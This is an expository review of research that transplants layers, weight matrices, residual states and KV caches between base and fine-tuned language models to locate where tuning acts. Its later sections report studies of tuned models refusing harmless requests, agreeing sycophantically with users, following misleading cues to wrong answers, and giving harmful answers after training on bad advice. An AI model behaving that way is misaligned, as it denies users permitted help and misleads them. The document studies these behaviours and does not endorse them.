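When the cue was a suggested answer, the exchange moved susceptibility 72 to 73 percent of the way to the other checkpoint's level in Tulu, and 61 to 62 percent in OLMo. In both models, it made the DPO checkpoint more susceptible and the later one less so. The intervals around all four figures excluded zero, though each figure was based on fewer than 60 items. Because the difference between the checkpoints was small, the exchange shifted the probability of the wrong answer by only a few percentage points. The models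 kept giving correct answers when there was no cue, so the new patterns had not simply damaged them.

Gupta and colleagues had decided in advance that the six middle layers must have more than twice the effect of the strongest control set. In Tulu they did not, because two random sets that included layer 17 recovered 63 to 74 percent of the difference. Layer 17 contains an attention head that strongly influences whether the model switches its answer, and exchanging that layer alone recovered 64 to 68 percent. The researchers then drew 20 new random sets of six layers in each pipeline, leaving out the middle layers and the layers with the most important heads for cues. All of these sets recovered less than 30 percent in both directions. The effect is thus concentrated around the middle of the network, but in Tulu it is not unique to the six layers the researchers had picked.

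Reinforcement learning may still have made the relevant change outside the middle layers. A model computes its attention patterns from the residual stream, so the donor's patterns at layer 10 also depend on what its lower layers wrote to the stream. The exchange shows that the two checkpoints behave differently largely because their middle layers have different attention patterns, but it doesn't show which weights cause those patterns to differ.

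An experiment on the base models suggests that the middle layers had this role before any tuning. Gupta and colleagues gave the Llama 3.1 8B base model questions in plain text and varied how strongly layers 10–15 attended to the cue. The cue raised the probability of the wrong option by 5 percentage points when they removed this attention, 18 points at its normal strength, and 23 points at four times that strength. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have strengthened a mechanism that pretraining had already produced. If a transplant shows a middle-layer effect of this kind, it has located the mechanism, but not necessarily the part of the model that tuning changed.

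### Copying single weight matrices

In *Beyond Learning*, Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) copied individual weight matrices, rather than whole layers, between Gemma 2 2B and its instruction-tuned version. They ran both models on math problems, measured the average size of each matrix's output, and copied the matrices whose averages differed most between the two models. They tried copying 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 matrices.

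With up to 512 tokens for each answer, the base model solved 3 of 50 problems and the tuned model solved 15. The best hybrid, a base model with 64 matrices from the tuned one, solved 7. Yoon and colleagues correctly describe this as 2.33 times the base model's accuracy, but the difference is only four problems. Even if the hybrid solved every problem that the base model solved, a standard exact test would give a p-value of 0.125, so the gain could easily be chance. A lucky result is even more likely because this hybrid was chosen as the best of five set sizes on the same 50 problems.

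Of the 64 copied matrices, 57 were attention matrices. Yoon and colleagues see this as a sign that instruction tuning mainly changes how tokens interact. But they selected matrices for large differences in activation, so the set shows where activations differed, not which matrices improved the answers. They report no comparison with randomly chosen matrices or with an equal number from the MLPs, and they do not say which layers the copied matrices came from.

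Yoon and colleagues' task also combines several skills. The prompt asked for a step-by-step solution with the final answer in a box, so a model could fail through bad math, the wrong format or running out of tokens. With a limit of 32 tokens, the base model got 5 answers right and the tuned model got 3. At 128 tokens, the base model got 3 right and the tuned model got 11. The length limit therefore affects how much of the difference between the two models comes from chat behavior, and it also changes recovery.

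### Which measure favors which depth

Comparisons of activations suggest that the upper layers carry more of the chat behavior. In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) found the ten nearest neighbors of each text in a collection, based on the similarity of their activations, then measured how much two models agreed on these neighbors. The base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B showed matching structure at all depths on ordinary web text, but agreed much less in the late layers on prompts containing instructions. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern with CKA, the similarity score between 0 and 1. In OLMo 2 32B, it stayed above 0.98 up to about layer 56 of 64, then fell to about 0.94.

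Such differences are weak evidence that tuning acted mainly on the upper layers, because a late state also contains the effects of all changes below it. If tuned lower layers detect an instruction and add a small signal to the residual stream, the upper layers may produce very different states even with their original weights. The result on web text fits this explanation, since without an instruction there would be no signal. It fits equally well with tuned upper layers that become active only on instructions, and only a transplant can distinguish the two explanations.

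| Measure | Depth it favors | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy after block swaps (Zhao and colleagues) | middle, by a tiny margin | swaps without intervals, parents barely differ |
| Distance from the final prediction (Zhou) | upper | MLP transplants, clearer for removing the delay than for adding it |
| Judged assistant style (Zhou) | upper | late MLPs necessary in one model |
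| Correct option letter in the chat template (Gupta and colleagues) | lower | first 12 layers sufficient in one model, other depths not reported |
| Response to misleading cues (Gupta and colleagues) | middle | attention patterns exchanged between two tuned checkpoints |
| Math answers with copied matrices (Yoon and colleagues) | none reported | 50 problems, gain could be chance |
| Similarity of activations (Wolfram and Schein, Zhao and colleagues) | upper | comparison without a transplant |

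The two results most relevant to chat behavior are compatible. Tuned lower layers let a base model find the right answer inside a chat template, and tuned late MLPs are necessary for Gemma to phrase its answers as an assistant would. The first skill involves reading the prompt and the second involves writing the reply, so they could plausibly depend on opposite ends of the network. Laubrock found that the lower layers can also change a model's judgments on plain text, so they do more than recognize the template.

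But the two experiments also differ in the model, the parts exchanged, the direction of the transplant and the length of the answer. A fairer comparison would put the tuned lower, middle and upper layers into the same base model one group at a time, have each hybrid generate complete replies, and score template use, format, tone and stopping separately.

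## Do tuned late layers work without the tuned early layers?

When Zhou put base late MLPs into the tuned Gemma 3 4B, its assistant style suffered. The rest of the network was still tuned, so the experiment did not show whether tuned late layers work without the tuned layers below them. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou tested this by running whole tuned upper layers on the base model's lower layers. The upper layers lost most of their effect in chat models, but none of it on math prompts in a model fine-tuned on mathematics.

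### Four combinations of lower and upper layers

Zhou cuts the base model and the tuned model at the same depth, about 60 percent of the way up. U_B and U_D are the residual-stream states that their lower layers produce at all token positions, and L_B and L_D are their upper layers (D stands for "descendant", Zhou's word for the tuned model). Either set of upper layers can run on either state, which gives the two original models and two hybrids.

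To compare them, Zhou needs a pair of tokens on which the two models differ. Both models continue the same plain-text prompt, without a chat template, and always choose their most probable token. The text stays identical as long as they agree. At their first disagreement, the tuned model's choice becomes t⁺ and the base model's choice becomes t⁻. The margin is

Y(U, L) = logit of t⁺ − logit of t⁻, when upper layers L run on state U

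In an invented example, both models continue a question about Australia with "The capital is". The tuned model then chooses "Canberra" and the base model chooses "a", so Y is the logit of "Canberra" minus the logit of "a". Y is normally negative in the base model and positive in the tuned model, and it can take any value in the hybrids.

The effect of replacing the base upper layers with tuned ones can now be measured twice, once on each state:

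Δ_B = Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B)

Δ_D = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B)

C = Δ_D − Δ_B

Zhou calls C the upstream-dependence interaction. If it is near zero, the tuned upper layers have about the same effect on the base state as on the tuned state. If it is positive, they have a larger effect on the tuned state, as in an AND gate. If it is negative, they have a larger effect on the base state. This can happen when the tuned lower layers already favor t⁺ strongly enough on their own that the upper layers have little to add, as in an OR gate.

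The same four margins can also be grouped the other way:

C = [Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_D)] − [Y(U_D, L_B) − Y(U_B, L_B)]

In this form, C measures how much more effect the tuned lower layers have beneath tuned upper layers than beneath base ones. It therefore shows that the two parts depend on each other, but not which part contains the learned change. Layers also depend on each other before any tuning. In *Functional Depth Is Learned*, Kim and Lim (2026) measured a similar interaction between neighboring layers within single models and found that it grew during pretraining in all seven models they tested.

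### The average over five model pairs

Zhou first compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5 32B. Half of the 600 prompts were conversational, a quarter asked for a particular format, and a quarter were about safety. The prompts produced 2,982 usable disagreements. The table shows the average margins in logits, measured relative to the base model's margin.

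| | Base upper layers | Tuned upper layers | Effect of the tuned upper layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base lower layers | 0 | 0.759 | Δ_B = 0.759 |
| Tuned lower layers | 2.552 | 4.991 | Δ_D = 2.439 |

The tuned upper layers have an effect of 2.439 logits when they run on the tuned early layers' state, and 0.759 logits, about 31 percent as much, when they run on the base state. The difference between the two effects, called the interaction, is 1.680 logits (95 percent interval 1.603 to 1.757). Across the five pairs, the effect on the base state ranged from about 20 to 44 percent of the effect on the tuned state, and the interaction ranged from 1.25 logits in Llama to 2.53 in Mistral.

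The value of 2.552 follows from the total difference of 4.991 logits between the two models. The tuned lower layers alone therefore moved the margin more than three times as far as the tuned upper layers alone, but they also made up more of the network. The two separate effects add up to only 3.311 logits. The remaining 1.680 appear only when both parts are tuned.

The tokens that the hybrids would choose show the same pattern. Replacing the base upper layers with tuned ones made t⁺ the top choice in 22.3 percent of cases on the base state and 51.3 percent on the tuned state. The second figure could hardly have been much higher, because tuned upper layers on the tuned state are the complete tuned model, whose top choice is t⁺ by definition. In nearly all the other cases, t⁺ must already have been the top choice with base upper layers. The hybrid with tuned lower layers thus chose t⁺ in nearly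 half of all cases, about twice as often as the hybrid with tuned upper layers.

The tuned upper layers changed the top choice in 48.6 percent of cases when they ran on the base state, without the tuned lower layers. This was almost as often as on the tuned state (52.9 percent). But more than half of the changes on the base state led to a token that neither original model had chosen.

The surviving share of 31 percent also depends on the prompts. In a test with more factual and reasoning questions, the tuned upper layers lowered the margin on the base state by 1.176 logits, so none of their effect survived. The interaction was more stable than the surviving share. It was 1.812 logits in this test, close to its value on the main prompts.

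Zhou also examined what the base state lacks, using five fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 8B and a cut just below the last three layers. Zhou took the differences between tuned and base states on one set of prompts and found the 256 directions, out of 4,096, along which they vary most. On new prompts, adding only the part of the difference along these directions recovered 63 percent of the missing margin. Adding the whole difference recovered 93 percent, random changes recovered nothing, and reversing the sign made the margin much worse. The missing contribution is thus fairly compact, and it is not unique to each model, since differences taken from another fine-tune of the same base also had some effect.

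### Seven fine-tunes of one base model

Some fine-tunes do not make the upper layers depend on tuned lower layers. Zhou compared seven released models that different developers had trained from Llama 3.1 8B, using the same 1,400 prompts and the same cut, with 19 layers below and 13 above.

| Tuned model | Main training | C in logits | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | math solutions | −0.54 | −0.67 to −0.41 |
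| Tulu 3, after SFT | instructions | 0.46 | 0.42 to 0.50 |
| R1-Distill | responses of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 1.39 | 1.27 to 1.51 |
| Meta Instruct | instructions and preferences | 1.57 | 1.45 to 1.69 |
| Hermes-3 | instructions | 1.65 | 1.56 to 1.74 |
| Tulu 3, after preference optimization | instructions and preferences | 1.73 | 1.64 to 1.83 |
| Tulu 3, final | the same, then reinforcement learning | 2.20 | 2.09 to 2.32 |

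OpenMath2 is the clearest exception. On math prompts, its upper layers raised the margin by 3.430 logits on the base state and by 3.275 on its own state. The interaction of −0.154 could be due to chance (interval −0.450 to 0.128). The math prompts do not explain this, because the instruction-tuned models had an average interaction of 1.670 logits on the same prompts. Tuning gave OpenMath2's upper layers a substantial effect that is just as strong when the lower layers have had no math tuning.

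A large effect inside the tuned model therefore does not show whether the upper layers need the tuned lower layers. On prompts about instructions and format, the final Tulu model's upper layers added 2.407 logits on the tuned model's state and 1.041 on the base model's state. Researchers with only the first figure could not tell this case from OpenMath2's. Zhou recommends that anyone who traces an effect of tuning to the late layers also measure it on the base model's state, which takes no new training.

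The contrast is less certain over longer text. When Zhou scored eight-token continuations of math prompts, OpenMath2's interaction was −4.67 logits with its own output head and +1.81 with the base model's. The choice of output head had made almost no difference to the average over the five chat models. Zhou found OpenMath2's near-zero interaction only for single tokens and does not treat it as a general property of math tuning.

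Further training does not always produce an interaction. Zhou trained two LoRA versions of Llama 3.1 8B to continue code or biomedical text. Their prediction loss on new text from these fields fell by 4.66 and 4.81 percent, but their interactions on the common prompts were only −0.002 and 0.018 logits. The biomedical version reached 0.283 logits on biomedical prompts, so dependence can be confined to the training domain. Because these were small fine-tunes, an interaction near zero is less informative for them than for OpenMath2, whose upper layers had clearly changed the model's predictions.

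In Tulu, the interaction rises with each stage of training. Part of this rise could come from the choice of tokens, since each checkpoint first disagrees with the base model at different places. Zhou repeated the test at the places where the final model disagrees with the base model, and scored all checkpoints on the same two tokens. The interaction still rose, from 0.419 logits after SFT to 1.216 after preference optimization and 1.455 in the final model. It rose similarly in OLMo 2, from 0.773 to 1.629 and then 1.924.

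Even at the places where Tulu's SFT checkpoint itself first disagrees with the base model, its interaction was only 0.401, compared with 1.322 for the final model. These places may be a fairer test of the SFT checkpoint, because it chose the final model's token in only 57 percent of cases in the previous test.

Even so, these stages don't show which training method causes the dependence, because each starts from the previous stage's weights and changes both the data and the training objective. Preference optimization might have added much less dependence to a different SFT checkpoint. R1-Distill and Hermes-3 differ from Tulu in even more ways, so their positions in the table aren't evidence about any single factor either.

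### The same answers requested by invented codes

Zhou made pairs of LoRA fine-tunes that learned the same responses to differently worded requests, to isolate that one difference in training. Each short problem appeared with four kinds of response: the plain answer, the answer in JSON or in XML (two structured data formats), and the answer spelled backwards. In one version of the training data, the prompt asked for the format in ordinary language. In the other, it used an invented code for each format, such as ::DAX::. Both versions used the same problems, target responses, number of training examples (1,928) and number of updates.

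Zhou trained three such pairs, with different random seeds, on each of two pretrained base models. Each fine-tuned model used the requested format in at least 99.8 percent of new cases. For the margin, t⁺ was now the first token of the target response, and t⁻ was the base model's most probable token other than t⁺ after a prompt with no format request. The table gives the interaction in logits for each run.

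| Base model | Seed | Ordinary language | Invented codes | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 60 | 0.83 | 3.88 | +3.05 |
| Qwen3 4B | 61 | 0.37 | 9.87 | +9.50 |
| Qwen3 4B | 62 | 1.58 | 5.71 | +4.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60 | −4.55 | −2.45 | +2.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61 | −6.22 | −2.50 | +3.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62 | −3.82 | 2.91 | +6.73 |

The codes raised the interaction by an average of 5.56 logits in Qwen (interval 3.07 to 9.47) and 4.18 in Llama (2.11 to 6.70). All six shifts, from three seeds in each model, were positive, which would happen only once in 64 experiments if the codes made no difference. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction, since each interval covers almost the whole range of its three seeds.

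The result for Qwen also depends considerably on the comparison token. Zhou first chose this token separately for the two versions, found that the choices matched in only 2 of 468 cases, and then switched to a shared token. Using only the logit of t⁺, the shift was still 4.13 in Llama but only 2.15 in Qwen, with an interval that nearly reaches zero (0.06 to 5.05). More than half of the shift in Qwen therefore came from the comparison token's logit.

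Two of the three Llama models trained on codes still had a negative interaction, meaning that their upper layers had a larger effect on the base model's state than on their own model's state. The codes made these two models more dependent on tuned lower layers than the ordinary requests did, but not enough to make the interaction positive. This may be because the tuned lower layers already led the base upper layers to produce the right format, which left less for the tuned upper layers to add.

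Zhou interprets the shift as a matter of routing. An ordinary request for JSON already produces a state in the base model that represents this format, and the tuned upper layers can work from that state. A new code has no meaning in the base model. If the tuned lower layers learn to interpret it, the upper layers don't receive that interpretation when they run on the base state. The behavior would then require both sets of tuned layers, like an AND gate, as in the made-up case of the code word that triggers French.

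But the experiment doesn't show that the lower layers interpret the codes. The upper layers could learn to do part of the interpreting, because they can still attend to the code's positions in the prompt. The interaction measures only how strongly the lower and upper layers depend on each other, and Zhou does not claim to have found a circuit or a rule that holds for all new skills.

Unfamiliar requests also can't be the whole explanation for chat models. Their users write in ordinary language, and Meta's instruction-tuned Llama still had a clearly positive interaction on such prompts, while the Llama models that Zhou trained on ordinary requests had strongly negative interactions. Something else in chat training must make the tuned late layers depend more on the tuned early layers. It may be the wider range of behavior that chat models have to learn, but the experiment didn't test this because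 it varied only the form of the request.

### How far the result holds

The exact depth of the cut matters little, since all five model pairs had a positive interaction at every depth tested. Averaged over the pairs, the interaction was 1.67 logits with a cut at 40 percent of the network's depth, 1.80 at 50 percent, 1.15 at 80 percent, and 0.34 when Zhou exchanged only the final layer. A decline toward the top is expected, because a higher cut exchanges fewer upper layers.

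The choice of token matters more, since the effect is much weaker at later disagreements than at the first. Much of the effect comes from the start of the answer. When Zhou left out disagreements in the first few tokens, the interaction fell from 1.455 to 0.770 logits for the final Tulu model and from 1.924 to 0.813 for OLMo 2. The pair of tokens alone does not create the effect, because scoring the same two tokens earlier in the text, where the models still agreed, gave only 3 percent of the interaction.

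Damage to the hybrids is another possible explanation for some of the result, but probably not all of it. A hybrid that had stopped working would probably favor neither token, so its margin would be near zero. If both hybrids had stopped working, their average margins would be about equal, but they differ by 1.8 logits. Zhou also replaced the difference between the two states with random changes of the same size. These produced an interaction 31 percent as large, which is too small to explain the result but suggests that disturbance alone could account for some of it. Correcting for a possible rotation between the two models' internal coordinates left the interaction unchanged.

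All these results concern the next token in a given text. Zhou came closest to testing whole answers, by using four instruction-tuned versions of Llama and scoring short continuations that the original models had written. The interaction was 1.50 logits for the first token and 2.71 for continuations of eight further tokens, but only 0.87 when the tokens in the tuned model's continuations were shuffled. So the dependence extends over coherent text, but the hybrids scored this text and did not write it.

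The choice of a single token can also affect a later answer. On grade-school math problems, Zhou took a point where Meta's instruction-tuned Llama and its base model chose different tokens, and made the tuned model continue from one or the other. It reached the right answer in 74.9 percent of cases with its own token and 71.7 percent with the base model's. For the final Tulu model, the figures were 80.9 and 78.4 percent. But the intact tuned model wrote everything after the chosen token. No test here measured how well a hybrid with base lower layers and tuned upper layers would answer if it wrote freely, and the survival of 31 percent of the margin does not mean that 31 percent of the chat behavior would survive.

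### Does tuning strengthen what the base model already had?

In an earlier experiment, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) moved internal results from tuned models into their base to find out whether tuning builds new mechanisms (*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*). Each model read which object was in each of seven boxes, then completed a sentence such as "Box F contains the". The Llama 7B base model named the right object in 66 percent of cases. Two versions fine-tuned only on arithmetic reached 82 percent.

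Prakash and colleagues first found 72 attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention part) that could do the task in the base model. When they replaced every other head's output with its average, these heads still reached 66 percent accuracy. The same heads reached 72 to 73 percent in the arithmetic models, more than the whole base model. Most of the mechanism therefore existed before tuning, although the arithmetic models used additional heads to reach their full accuracy.

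Prakash and colleagues then ran a base and a tuned model on the same text and replaced the outputs of selected heads in the base model with those from the tuned one. Replacing the outputs of the heads that fetch the object's name raised the base model to the tuned model's accuracy. Replacing those of the heads that pass on the object's position also helped considerably. They concluded that tuning had strengthened an existing mechanism.

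The researchers replaced outputs rather than weights, so their result doesn't show whether tuning changed the fetching heads themselves or the tuned layers below gave the same heads better input. Copying the heads' weights into the base model and running them on the base model's own state would distinguish these explanations, as Δ_B does for whole upper layers.

Gupta and colleagues gave tuned models the base model's query and output weights for the heads that make a model follow misleading hints. The tuned models still switched to the suggested wrong answer almost as often as before. Copying the SFT model's early layers into the base model made the base model switch more often. For this behavior, the difference between the base and tuned models therefore does not lie in the copied head weights.

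Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found something similar when they compared the heads behind a model's agreement with a user's opinion. The late heads' effects were nearly the same in the base and tuned models (correlation 0.96). The ten early heads with the strongest effects in the tuned model were more than twice as strong there as in the base model. Choosing heads by their strength after tuning exaggerates the increase, but across all early heads the effects were still about a third larger in the tuned model.

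A mechanism in the upper layers can therefore become stronger without any change to its own weights. In Zhou's test, such a mechanism would add nothing to Δ_B or Δ_D, because the base upper layers contain it too. Its gain would instead be part of the 2.55-logit shift in the margin from putting tuned lower layers beneath base upper layers.

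## How do tuned early layers change the answer?

In the five model pairs that Zhou compared, tuned lower layers moved the next-token margin about halfway from the base model's value to the tuned model's, even though all the layers above them came from the base model. The tuned layers must therefore add something to the residual stream that the base model's upper layers can use. When a prompt contains a text and a question about it, tuning could change the states at the text's tokens, which would change how the model represents the text. It could also change the states at the tokens after the text, which would change what the model takes from the text to answer the question. Laubrock tested both possibilities, starting with the German texts whose authorship the models had to judge.

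### A judgment that tuning made worse

The models' internal states contained far more information about authorship than their answers showed. Laubrock trained linear probes (simple classifiers) on the states at the last token of the prompt, two thirds of the way up the network. On the textbook summaries, the probes had a median d′ of 3.70, where 0 is guessing and the highest value the test could measure was only slightly above 3.70. A classifier that used only word frequencies was also nearly perfect, so the task didn't require deep understanding. Yet the Apertus base model's answers had a d′ of only 0.43, and the OLMo 2 7B base model's answers had a d′ of −0.12.

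SFT lowered both scores. The table shows Laubrock's results from combining base and SFT layers. Both models have 32 layers, and the numbers in brackets are the lower layers taken from the first-named model.

| Model | Apertus 1.5 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| Tuned (SFT) | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Tuned lower layers, base upper layers | −0.50 (8) | −0.48 (6) |
| Base lower layers, tuned upper layers | 0.59 (8) | −0.01 (16) |

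In OLMo 2, six tuned layers were enough to produce the whole decline. No single layer caused the decline in either model. The effect built up over layers 3 to 8 in Apertus and layers 1 to 14 in OLMo 2.

The attention parts and MLPs of the tuned early layers both contributed to the change. When Laubrock restored only the base attention parts in the first 8 layers of the tuned Apertus, its score rose from −0.04 to 0.17. Restoring only the base MLPs raised it to 0.18, and restoring both raised it to 0.59. In OLMo 2, restoring the base MLPs in the first 16 layers brought the score back almost completely, to −0.09, while restoring the base attention parts raised it only to −0.35.

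The hybrids' exact scores are best read with some caution, because several fell outside the range of the two original models. Laubrock scored 18 hybrids of each model on the summaries, and six from Apertus and four from OLMo 2 reliably did so. An Apertus hybrid with a single tuned layer under 31 base layers scored 0.73, better than either original. The hybrid with 8 tuned layers put only 39 percent of its probability on the two permitted answers, compared with 68 percent for the base model and 83 percent for the tuned one.

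On Laubrock's control task of judging factual statements, only 1 of 28 hybrids fell reliably outside the range of its parents. But the original models scored between 1.37 and 1.78 on this task, far from chance. A small disturbance rarely changes how a model ranks two statements when it clearly prefers the right one, but can reorder many texts when the model's preferences are almost equal, as on the textbook summaries. A better control would be a judgment near chance that tuning had not changed, and Laubrock did not run one.

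The scores also measure graded preferences, which can shift without changing the model's answer. Across the three kinds of text, base and final models gave the same answer to more than 95 percent of the texts in 23 of 36 conditions. On the summaries, the final OLMo 2 model scored 0.32 lower than its base model with the original prompt but 0.18 higher with a paraphrased one. The stitching results for OLMo 2 therefore explain a decline that depends on how the question is worded.

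On the short chat messages, the first 8 tuned layers of Apertus were necessary but, as described earlier, not sufficient. OLMo 2 behaved similarly, although tuning had improved its judgments of these messages, from −0.07 to 0.38. Replacing the first 4 tuned layers with base layers removed most of that gain (0.10). In the base model, replacing the first 8 layers with tuned ones produced no gain (−0.07), while replacing the first 16 produced most of it (0.27). The early layers therefore mattered for both kinds of text, and both where tuning improved judgments and where it worsened them, but on the chats they were not enough without tuned middle layers.

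### Following the change through the prompt

Laubrock's prompt consisted of an instruction naming the two alternatives, the text, the question, and a cue for the answer, in that order. Information about the text can reach the answer only through the positions after the text. To find which positions carried the effect of tuning at each depth, Laubrock swapped the two models' residual-stream states after a single layer, at selected positions only.

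At layer 16, exchanging the states of the text tokens made no difference. The Apertus base model still scored 0.43 with the tuned model's text states, and the tuned model stayed near chance (−0.11) with the base model's. Exchanging the states at the positions after the text had the full effect in both directions. In Apertus, base states raised the tuned model from −0.04 to 0.41, and tuned states lowered the base model from 0.43 to −0.42. In OLMo 2, base states raised the tuned model from −0.50 to 0.04, and tuned states lowered the base model from −0.12 to −0.61.

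The text states may still matter, because replacing them at layer 16 may be too late. By then, the later positions have already drawn on the recipient's own text states in the layers below. Laubrock therefore repeated the exchange on the summaries at 12 depths between layers 2 and 32. In OLMo 2, the text states had no effect at any of these depths. In Apertus, inserting the tuned model's text states at layers 2 to 12 lowered the base model's score from 0.43 to between 0.21 and 0.33, a drop equal to 22 to 46 percent of the difference between the two models. From layer 14 upward, they had no effect.

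In OLMo 2, the tuned model's states at the instruction before the text also transferred 34 to 48 percent of the difference at layers 6 to 10, about as much as its states after the text did at those layers. The tuned lower layers thus change the states in several parts of the prompt, and by about layer 14 the positions after the text contain the result.

When the question came first, the decline persisted, and text states at layer 16 still changed d′ by at most 0.12. But the few positions after the text, which now held only the cue "Antwort:" ("Answer:"), transferred the whole difference in one of four cases and 42 to 49 percent in the others. The effects of exchanging each part of the prompt separately did not add up to the effect of exchanging them all, so the parts must interact.

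Probe results support the view that tuning changed the text states less than the later ones. A probe trained on one model's text states worked almost as well on the other's, losing at most 0.15 in d′ on average at every depth. At the last prompt position, the average loss reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. On the summaries, however, probes at the text positions usually reached the maximum score, where small losses would not show. The chats are better evidence because scores there were lower, and the largest loss in any model was still only 0.16.

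Like other activation patching, this exchange cannot show where the change was computed. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2026) instead grafts selected tuned weights onto the pretrained model, because replacing parts of the residual stream overwrites earlier information. Loos and Eberle describe this method as using tuned weights only at chosen token positions. In Apertus, one could run the first 8 tuned layers only at the positions after the text and base layers everywhere else. If the score still fell to −0.50, using the tuned layers at those positions would be enough to cause the drop. If it didn't, the altered instruction or text states would have to contribute.

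### A judgment that tuning repaired

Tuning greatly improved another judgment, whether negated statements are true, and the decisive layers for it were higher up. Laubrock tested models on statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The OLMo 2 base model had a d′ of 0.80, and the Apertus base model had −0.88, so it tended to rank true statements below false ones. After SFT, OLMo 2 scored 3.36 and Apertus scored 4.54, the highest measurable value. Probes decoded the truth of the statements perfectly in both base models, so here too the information was present before tuning.

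The base models may have been ignoring the word "not". Probes trained on simple statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" ranked false negated statements above true ones, with a d′ of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. They had apparently learned whether a city and a country belong together. After SFT, probes trained the same way ranked the negated statements correctly. Laubrock did not test whether the base models' answers to individual statements varied with the probes' scores.

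For the transplants, Laubrock used 300 pairs of statements, which gives slightly different scores for the original models and a maximum of 4.15.

| Model | OLMo 2 7B | Apertus 1.5 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.63 | −0.87 |
| Tuned (SFT) | 3.20 | 4.15 |
| 8 base layers, 24 tuned layers | 3.76 | 4.15 |
| 16 base layers, 16 tuned layers | 0.38 | −0.94 |

The first 8 tuned layers were not necessary for the improvement, but replacing the first 16 with base layers removed it completely. In Apertus, replacing the first 12 left a score of 1.33. Putting the first 8 tuned layers under base layers gave a score of 1.21, and putting the first 12 there gave the full 4.15. The improvement therefore depends mostly on layers 9 to 16, and to some extent on the layers below them in Apertus. The same SFT checkpoints had lost the authorship judgment largely through earlier layers, so one round of training can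 change different judgments at different depths.

The two models also differed in where the repair first appeared in the prompt. In OLMo 2, it began at the statement. The table shows what share of the improvement the base model gained from receiving the tuned model's states at one set of positions, across 100 pairs of statements.

| Layer in OLMo 2 | States of the statement | States after the statement |
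|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% |
| 14 | 67% | 52% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% |

At layer 12, the tuned model's representation of the statement was enough for most of the repair, and the base model's upper layers could use it. A few layers later, the information had moved to the positions after the statement. SFT had changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement, whatever question follows. The question came first in this prompt, so the tuned model could have read the statement with the task in mind, but when Laubrock put the statement first, the statement's states still transferred 75 percent of the repair at layer 12.

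In Apertus, by contrast, the states of the statement transferred at most 23 percent of the repair, while the states after it already transferred 96 percent at layer 10. Two Gemma 3 models fell between these cases, though their base versions put only 19 and 26 percent of their probability on the permitted answers. In Gemma 3 4B, the altered statement was necessary for the repair but far from sufficient. The tuned model's statement states gave the base model at most 19 percent of the repair, but putting the base model's statement states into the tuned model removed almost all of it, lowering the score from 3.42 to 0.09 at layer 11.

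The training data may explain why judgments of truth improved and judgments of authorship did not. Laubrock searched OLMo 2's SFT data and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. To test this idea, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model with LoRA on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 authorship judgments of news texts. With correct labels, the score on textbook summaries rose to 1.39, compared with 0.03 with random labels. The score on the short chats fell to −0.58 with correct labels, compared with −0.21 with random labels.

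The features that the answer uses could explain that drop. A probe trained on news in the untouched base model also ranked the chats backward, because the features that mark AI news do not mark AI chat messages. After training with correct labels, the model's answers to individual chats correlated with this probe's scores (0.68, compared with 0.04 after random labels). Training had made the answer depend on features that the base model already represented. However, the experiment did not reproduce the decline in OLMo 2's official SFT or locate the new dependence in particular layers.

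### Exchanging the KV cache

Laubrock's models answered with a single word. In a longer answer, the tuned weights also process every generated token, so a behavior might come from the states they computed for the prompt or from their computation during generation. Loos and Eberle used the cache exchange described earlier to separate these two sources in Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. Because their base models were already instruction-tuned, the results concern what further, narrow fine-tuning adds to a chat model.

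They used LoRA to train each model on 12 behaviors, which they divide into three classes:

- Response conventions: always answering in German, writing only in lowercase, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step when told to give only a number.
- Dispositions: giving harmful answers to unrelated questions after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice (three separate behaviors), and endorsing users' false claims.
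- Task capabilities: turning shipping records into JSON, parsing requests into a tree of labels, and transcribing Georgian and Hungarian words into phonetic symbols.

With the tuned model's cache, the base model adopted most of the conventions and, to a substantial degree, the dispositions. For example, the Qwen2.5 model trained on bad medical advice gave harmful answers 7.2 percent of the time. Its base model gave none on its own, but gave them 4.8 percent of the time when it used the tuned cache for the prompt and the answer so far. The capabilities generally did not transfer, except for some of the phonetic transcription.

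The opposite exchange mostly gave matching results. Tuned models usually lost their conventions and dispositions when they wrote from the base model's cache, and kept their capabilities when the exchange covered only the prompt. By the definitions used for layers, the tuned cache was both sufficient and necessary for most conventions and dispositions, and neither for most capabilities. Exceptions included the lowercase habit, which reached only about 48 percent in the Qwen2.5 base model, and Llama's step-by-step reasoning, which continued with either cache, perhaps because its base model already reasoned that way at times.

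The difference between the classes makes sense if the altered prompt states act like an instruction. Loos and Eberle note that explicit prompting could produce all of the conventions. A base model can already write German, so its context only has to make it do so. The parsing task uses 117 intents and 77 slot labels that appear only in the training data, and the base model has never learned to write them in the required way. This account describes what ordinary fine-tuning puts into the cache, which could in principle hold more. Loos and Eberle report that other researchers matched the accuracy of fine-tuning on reasoning tasks by training cache entries directly.

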